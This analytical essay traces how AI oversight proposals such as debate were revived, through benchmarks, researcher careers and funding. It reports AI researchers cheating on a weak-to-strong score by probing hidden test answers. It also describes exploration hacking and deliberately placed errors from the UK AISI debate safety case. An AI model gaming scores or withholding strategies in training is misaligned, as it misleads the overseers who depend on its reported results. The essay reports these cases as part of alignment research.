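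| Approval-based training | Tasks made for *MONA*, 2025 | 2025 | Neither |

Debate has two rows because its researchers began with an existing test, QuALITY, and then built a better one. In a December 2023 talk, Bowman explained why QuALITY, which his own group at New York University had built, was no longer enough. In a long enough debate, the debaters would quote the whole story, and the judge could just read it. The stories were also available online, so judges could not have internet access.

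David Rein, who had worked on the debates between people, therefore led the creation of GPQA, a set of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts answered only 34% correctly after searching the web for more than half an hour on average, while experts in the field reached 65%. Guessing would give 25%. Sandwiching needs this kind of gap between laypeople and experts. But GPQA appeared after the human debates had finished, so it was a result of the revival of debate, not a cause.

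The SafeLife experiments came before the new impact penalty, as the benchmark explanation predicts, but the six-year gap between them makes a causal link doubtful.

Amplification also shows that researchers may not test a proposal even when a general method of measuring it exists. Three years after Bowman and colleagues tried sandwiching, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed amplification and recursive reward modelling among the techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks. This assessment is arguably too strict, given the work on book summaries and critiques, but researchers had clearly done much less with these proposals than with debate.

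### Known answers and shared benchmarks

The debate experiments all needed questions with known answers so that researchers could check whether the judge was right. This is a much weaker requirement than a shared benchmark. The digits in the 2018 pixel game had known answers, and so did the physics problems that Barnes and Christiano gave their debaters. Researchers could also write their own questions, as Carro and colleagues did in 2026, partly so that the answers would not be in the AI judges' training data.

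Measuring whether debate helps therefore required questions with known answers. Such questions were available throughout the quiet years, so they cannot explain why the experiments resumed when they did. QuALITY probably made the work easier, since its questions had already been tested.

Researchers continued to choose their own measures after the agent score difference appeared. Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1, Jiang and colleagues counted correct verdicts, and Carro and colleagues measured how far judges moved from their earlier beliefs. The baselines differed too. Debate research therefore continued without a common measure, which made its results hard to compare.

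### Whether measurable targets attract researchers

Cotra expected practical work on existing models to help the field grow, because funders and other researchers could judge more easily whether a paper was progress, and newcomers would not need the hard-to-define taste that conceptual research requires. She thought a good software engineer might retrain in six to twelve months and begin contributing.

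It is hard to find people who joined for this reason. One commenter on the post wrote that OpenAI was already doing similar work, largely because of Christiano's influence, and another said the same of Ought. The post may therefore have described a trend more than it started one. Although QuALITY and GPQA were both publicly available by then, *Safetywashing* (2024), a critical study of safety benchmarks, observed that scalable oversight had become popular with some researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic but had attracted little interest elsewhere.

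The clearest example of a score attracting effort is Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on training a strong model with only a weak model as its teacher. Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single objective score, the share of the performance gap recovered. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% if it trained on correct answers. If the strong model reaches 75% with the weak teacher, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points and scores 0.75.

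Two human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The AI researchers reached 0.97 after five days, at a cost of about $18,000. This problem is newer than the seven proposals, so the result is not a revival of any of them. But it suggests that AI researchers could now do a lot of work very cheaply on any proposal with a reliable automatic score, even if no human researcher is interested in it.

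### What a score leaves out

One objection is that researchers will work on whatever is easy to score. A commenter on Cotra's post warned in 2021 that "you get what you can measure", meaning work that looks good to human supervisors without being good.

*Safetywashing* provides some evidence for a related worry, that safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. Across chat models, scores on GPQA and QuALITY correlated with general capability at 77.7% and 88.8%. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in its models as progress on oversight. GPQA has become a standard test of new models, though that was not its main intended purpose.

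This objection is weaker against the debate experiments themselves, because the correlations concern models that answer the questions alone. A debate experiment can keep the models fixed and compare the judge's accuracy under different rules, so better models would not explain a difference in accuracy. *Safetywashing* makes a similar distinction for calibration measures, some of which are useful for comparing methods on one model but misleading for comparing models. The problem also varies between benchmarks. MACHIAVELLI, which Overman and Bayati used for their impact penalty, had a correlation of about −50%, so a more capable model does not automatically score better on it.

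The AI researchers' cheating showed more directly how a score can mislead. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports several examples. On mathematics problems, one AI researcher found that the most common answer was usually right and had the strong model choose it, ignoring the teacher. Others worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The team had tried to make the tasks hard to cheat on, but none of them had predicted these tricks. They disqualified the entries that cheated, and now think that designing good evaluations is becoming a bigger obstacle than coming up with ideas.

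A method that raises a score without gaming it may still not help in real use. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on new mathematics tasks and 47% on coding. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied it poorly. For oversight methods such as debate, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production, so the measures have not yet led to a practical revival that outsiders can confirm.

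## Careers, institutions and funding: the record of dates

Two of the five candidate conditions are that an original author had to hold an influential post and that new funding had to arrive. Dates are a good test of both. Most of the record concerns the debate proposal, whose three authors, Irving, Christiano and Amodei, all worked at OpenAI in 2018.

### Where the three authors went

Irving kept working on debate as he changed employers. He led the Reflection Team at OpenAI, then the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind, and in April 2024 joined the British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he moved because safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and because he thought he could do more good by helping governments coordinate than by staying on a company's safety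 team. He didn't present the job as a way to get debate working.

*Reflections on AISI* describes how he divided his time there, as Research Director and later as Chief Scientist. At first, about 80% of his technical advice concerned safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). By the end, about 20% concerned alignment, and the rest covered most of the institute's other research. So if he advanced debate there, he probably did so as much by setting up a team as through his own research.

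Around the middle of 2026, Irving and six others founded Resolution, a non-profit that does alignment research. Three of the seven came from the UK institute and four from Timaeus, a smaller research group that studies how neural networks learn. They launched it as Sequent but renamed it two weeks later because a month-old start-up already had that name, as Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*.

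Christiano's career took him away from his old proposals. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. He then became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, his job there was to test advanced models for capabilities that matter to national security. The institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Christiano became an adviser there.

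On 9 September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the OpenAI company, and the board committee that oversees safety at both. Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) that he also had a seat on the company's board, but the Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer there. He was still on the Foundation's board in mid-November, when Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) reported on an interview with him.

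Christiano's seat on the OpenAI board is influential, but he joined years after the revivals. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) said he was joining because he saw a serious risk that people would soon lose control of AI and thought better oversight at OpenAI could reduce it. He did not mention debate, amplification or approval-based training.

Amodei co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and came to control far more staff and computing power than either of the others.

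### Who wrote the later papers

None of the three co-wrote the papers on the main debate experiments of 2022 to 2024. Those experiments were centred on New York University and had overlapping teams. Much the same team ran both studies with freelance writers, and Michael and Rein worked on both the debates between people in 2023 and the training by self-play in 2024.

The theory depended more on one of the original authors, Irving, who co-wrote all three papers led by Brown-Cohen. But DeepMind researchers remained co-authors on the later two after he had left for the UK institute, so the work did not simply move with him.

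People can influence research without being listed as authors. Quanta Magazine attributes the experiments by Khan and colleagues to Anthropic, which Amodei runs. Google DeepMind published its experiments in July 2024, three months after Irving left the company, and he may well have helped to interest people there in the idea. But a similar connection is hard to find for the first experiments at New York University, which were enough to restart the work.

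Irving led a team at DeepMind, but researchers elsewhere still published the first clear successes. This also counts against the idea that an influential author was what had been missing.

It is harder to tell whether theoretical work on debate would have restarted without Irving. The outsiders who published theoretical papers in 2026 could build on his, so their work does not show this. The work on debate-like games from late 2023 is better evidence that the theory would have restarted anyway.

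Christiano's other proposals give mixed evidence on whether a proposal needs its author. He left OpenAI in 2021, the year of the book summaries, and researchers have since done comparatively little with amplification as a method of supervision. But approval-based training, which was also his idea, came back in 2025 without him.

### The UK institute's agenda

In May 2025 UK AISI's alignment team published a research agenda that began with debate. The team planned to sketch a safety case for a promising proposal to find holes in the argument, restate those holes as problems in established fields such as theoretical computer science, and pay specialists in those fields to solve them. UK AISI thought there were already enough well-defined problems for about ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment.

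In the first sketch, an AI company has trained a model by debate and wants to use it for AI research. One copy of the model answers the developers' questions but cannot run any code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours on a job that would take a person one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre.

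To show that the second copy is safe, UK AISI says a developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers, provided that both sides play it well.
3. The model goes on behaving in much the same way once it is in use, because debate training continues.
4. In this setting, it is safe enough for the model to be right most of the time.

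The fourth claim limits where the argument applies. Suppose the model makes 10,000 decisions between resets and gets 1% of them wrong. If it would take 500 bad decisions to do serious damage, those 100 errors are tolerable, but if one is enough, the argument fails. A sufficiently capable model might also choose where to make its errors, and 100 chosen errors could do far more harm than 100 random ones.

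The institute's researchers did not think anybody could yet make a strong case of this kind. The largest gap concerns the first claim. A model might deliberately avoid some strategies during training, which is called exploration hacking. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning of it. Training cannot reinforce a move that the debater never tries, so the debates would appear to have settled even though the best play was still missing. The researchers had several ideas for detecting this but no reliable method. They also admitted that their reason for treating it as the main danger at this stage was "mostly a hunch", and they left the space for evidence in their diagram empty.

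The second claim needs a form of debate in which obfuscated arguments do not win. The sketch relied on prover-estimator debate, which the researchers had not yet published and which works only for stable arguments. The claim also needs human judges who are right often enough, but people may be consistently wrong about certain topics, or a model may find ways to manipulate them. One idea was to assume that people answer some unknown fraction of questions wrongly, and to have the protocol report uncertainty whenever that many errors could change the result.

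None of these gaps is a lack of capable language models, and several would have been just as open in 2019. The agenda therefore looks more like a continuation of Irving's earlier work than a response to better testbeds. One commenter on the agenda did not expect debate to succeed, but was glad that it led to subproblems that would be useful even if it failed.

The institute's influence is clearest in the research it offered to fund. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a call for proposals, included a list of questions about human judges based on Irving and Askell's 2019 essay. It also invited researchers to use people in place of language models wherever the models were not yet good enough. Suggested projects included testing prover-estimator debate with human participants and trying to reproduce the benefits of cross-examination, which the 2023 debates between people had left out.

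So an original author did reach a position where his old questions could attract public money, but only after outsiders had been running experiments for about three years.

### What the first experiments cost

The early debate experiments were fairly cheap. At the rates the researchers paid, the written arguments in Parrish and colleagues' first study cost around $5,400, and the judging in Khan and colleagues' experiments cost at least $35,000.

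Many university research budgets or company teams could have covered these studies. A new donor may have been involved, but the sums were small enough that other funders could easily have replaced it, so new funding would not have been necessary for the revival. Training debaters and running very large tests cost more, but Google DeepMind, which ran the largest test of 2024, already had the models and the staff.

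OpenAI's Superalignment grants came too late to start these experiments. OpenAI announced the $10 million programme in December 2023, after Michael and colleagues had finished collecting their debates in August and Khan and colleagues had begun trials with human judges in November. The grants included scalable oversight among their topics and could have supported later experiments. Leike, who had co-written the proposal for recursive reward modelling, then co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team.

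### The Alignment Project

The UK institute launched a much larger fund, the Alignment Project, on 30 July 2025. It had over £15 million from several governments, companies and charities, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each, and Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million in computing credits. In the announcement, Irving called alignment "under-resourced". He and his co-authors had not named money as an obstacle in their 2018 and 2019 papers, although somebody launching a fund has an obvious reason to stress the need for one.

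By February 2026 the total had passed £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Resolution's founders round it up to £30 million. The first grants went to about 60 projects in eight countries, an average of roughly £450,000 each. The money funded many kinds of alignment research, including learning theory and cognitive science, so only part of it can have gone to debate or any other old proposal.

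The fund may also be less permanent than it looked. The government promised a second round for summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely this year. The institute does expect to offer other academic grants.

### Resolution and the case for scale

In 2026, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) granted Resolution far more than that, up to $160 million. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed, and Resolution will get the other $52 million only if it hires well and needs the computing power. The funder confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation.

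The new money came from an existing funder. Cotra worked there when she proposed sandwiching in 2021, and it also supported the Minecraft experiments on assistance games. It had become willing to spend more, and to spend it faster.

In their launch post, Resolution's founders explained why they wanted a large organisation, with 40 to 80 staff within two years. They argued that small non-profits had produced theory, but that none had yet changed how companies train their most advanced models. The founders want AI systems to do much of the research, which requires skilled engineers and a great deal of computing. AI companies may also refuse to share their best models with an organisation that cannot protect them, and good security costs less per project when many projects share it.

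They also expect different kinds of theory to help each other. In debate, for example, a proof may show that honest play is the best strategy, but this is useless if ordinary training never finds that strategy. A theory of how neural networks learn might predict whether it will. If separate organisations exchanged ideas only every six months, and superintelligence arrived in a few years, they would have time for only a few exchanges.

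These arguments, from founders who were trying to raise money and recruit staff, are reasonable about the next few years but are not evidence about the revivals that had already happened. A handful of authors proved each of the new theorems on debate, and the first experiments usually needed a few dozen people. If anything, the founders' account fits a later stage, in which researchers want to turn a proposal that works on paper into one that companies use.

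They wrote that a shortage of experienced researchers who could help found new organisations was one of the things preventing funders from spending their money. They acknowledged that Resolution might worsen the shortage, since it would recruit from the same small group and had no plans to hire people who still needed much supervision. In 2024, Irving had similarly described every part of safety research as understaffed.

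If they are right, funding cannot quickly produce the kind of person who revives a proposal. Resolution's founding, for example, moved experienced people out of two existing groups and added none to the field. The hiring condition on the last $52 million suggests that the funder also saw a risk that Resolution would not find enough experienced people.

### Whether people and money followed the results

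The table sets the main dates side by side.

| Date | Research on debate | People and institutions | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Original proposal | All three authors at OpenAI | – |
| 2021 | – | Christiano leaves OpenAI; Amodei co-founds Anthropic | – |
| 2022 | Experiments with freelance writers | Irving leads a team at DeepMind | – |
| 2023 | Debates between people; doubly-efficient debate | – | OpenAI's Superalignment grants, December |
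| 2024 | First clear successes with language models | Irving joins the UK institute, April | – |
| 2025 | Prover-estimator debate | UK agenda and debate safety case, May | Alignment Project, over £15 million, July |
| 2026 | Critic experiments, training with debate, new theory | Irving co-founds Resolution; Christiano joins the OpenAI Foundation's board | Alignment Project passes £27 million; up to $160 million for Resolution |

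On one reading, people and money followed results. The dates support this for the start of the revival, since every large grant in the table came after researchers had resumed experiments and theory. Resolution's founders also justified their timing by pointing to what AI systems could now do, especially in mathematics. The UK institute's reading lists include the experiments of 2022 and 2023.

Funding for debate followed the experimental results, but the timing doesn't establish that the results caused it. Governments and donors were putting more money into all kinds of AI safety work during these years, mostly because AI was improving so quickly. Debate might have received a share even if the experiments had gone badly. The first ones did go badly, and the UK institute still chose debate as its starting point, under a chief scientist who had helped invent it.

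The other reading, that people and money sustained work that would otherwise have lapsed, is plausible for the theory. Irving worked on it at two employers over about three years, and the UK institute gave him colleagues, a list of open problems and a fund for outsiders who wanted to solve them. Amplification had no comparable sponsor after 2021 and received much less attention.

This reading is hard to test because nobody has seen what happens to debate without such support. The theory was quiet between 2020 and 2023 even though Irving and Christiano both had good research posts, which suggests that support is not enough. The grant for Turner's work on impact penalties did not prevent a decline either. The experiments have had so many authors since 2022 that no single departure is likely to end them.

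Irving's departure from the UK institute may be a better test. UK AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute* still has an alignment section, but its only vacancy is to lead work on the risks of AI agents. One job advertisement is very weak evidence that the institute's interests have changed. If its researchers stop working on debate over the next year or two while outside groups with their own funding continue, that will suggest that the institute's interest depended on Irving but the wider revival did not.

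Future funding may depend more on the original authors than past funding did. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next increase depended on two AI companies selling shares to the public. Resolution's founders expect much of the new money to come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people made rich by Anthropic's share sale. Christiano now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Amodei runs Anthropic. Neither has promised to spend any of the new money on their old proposals.
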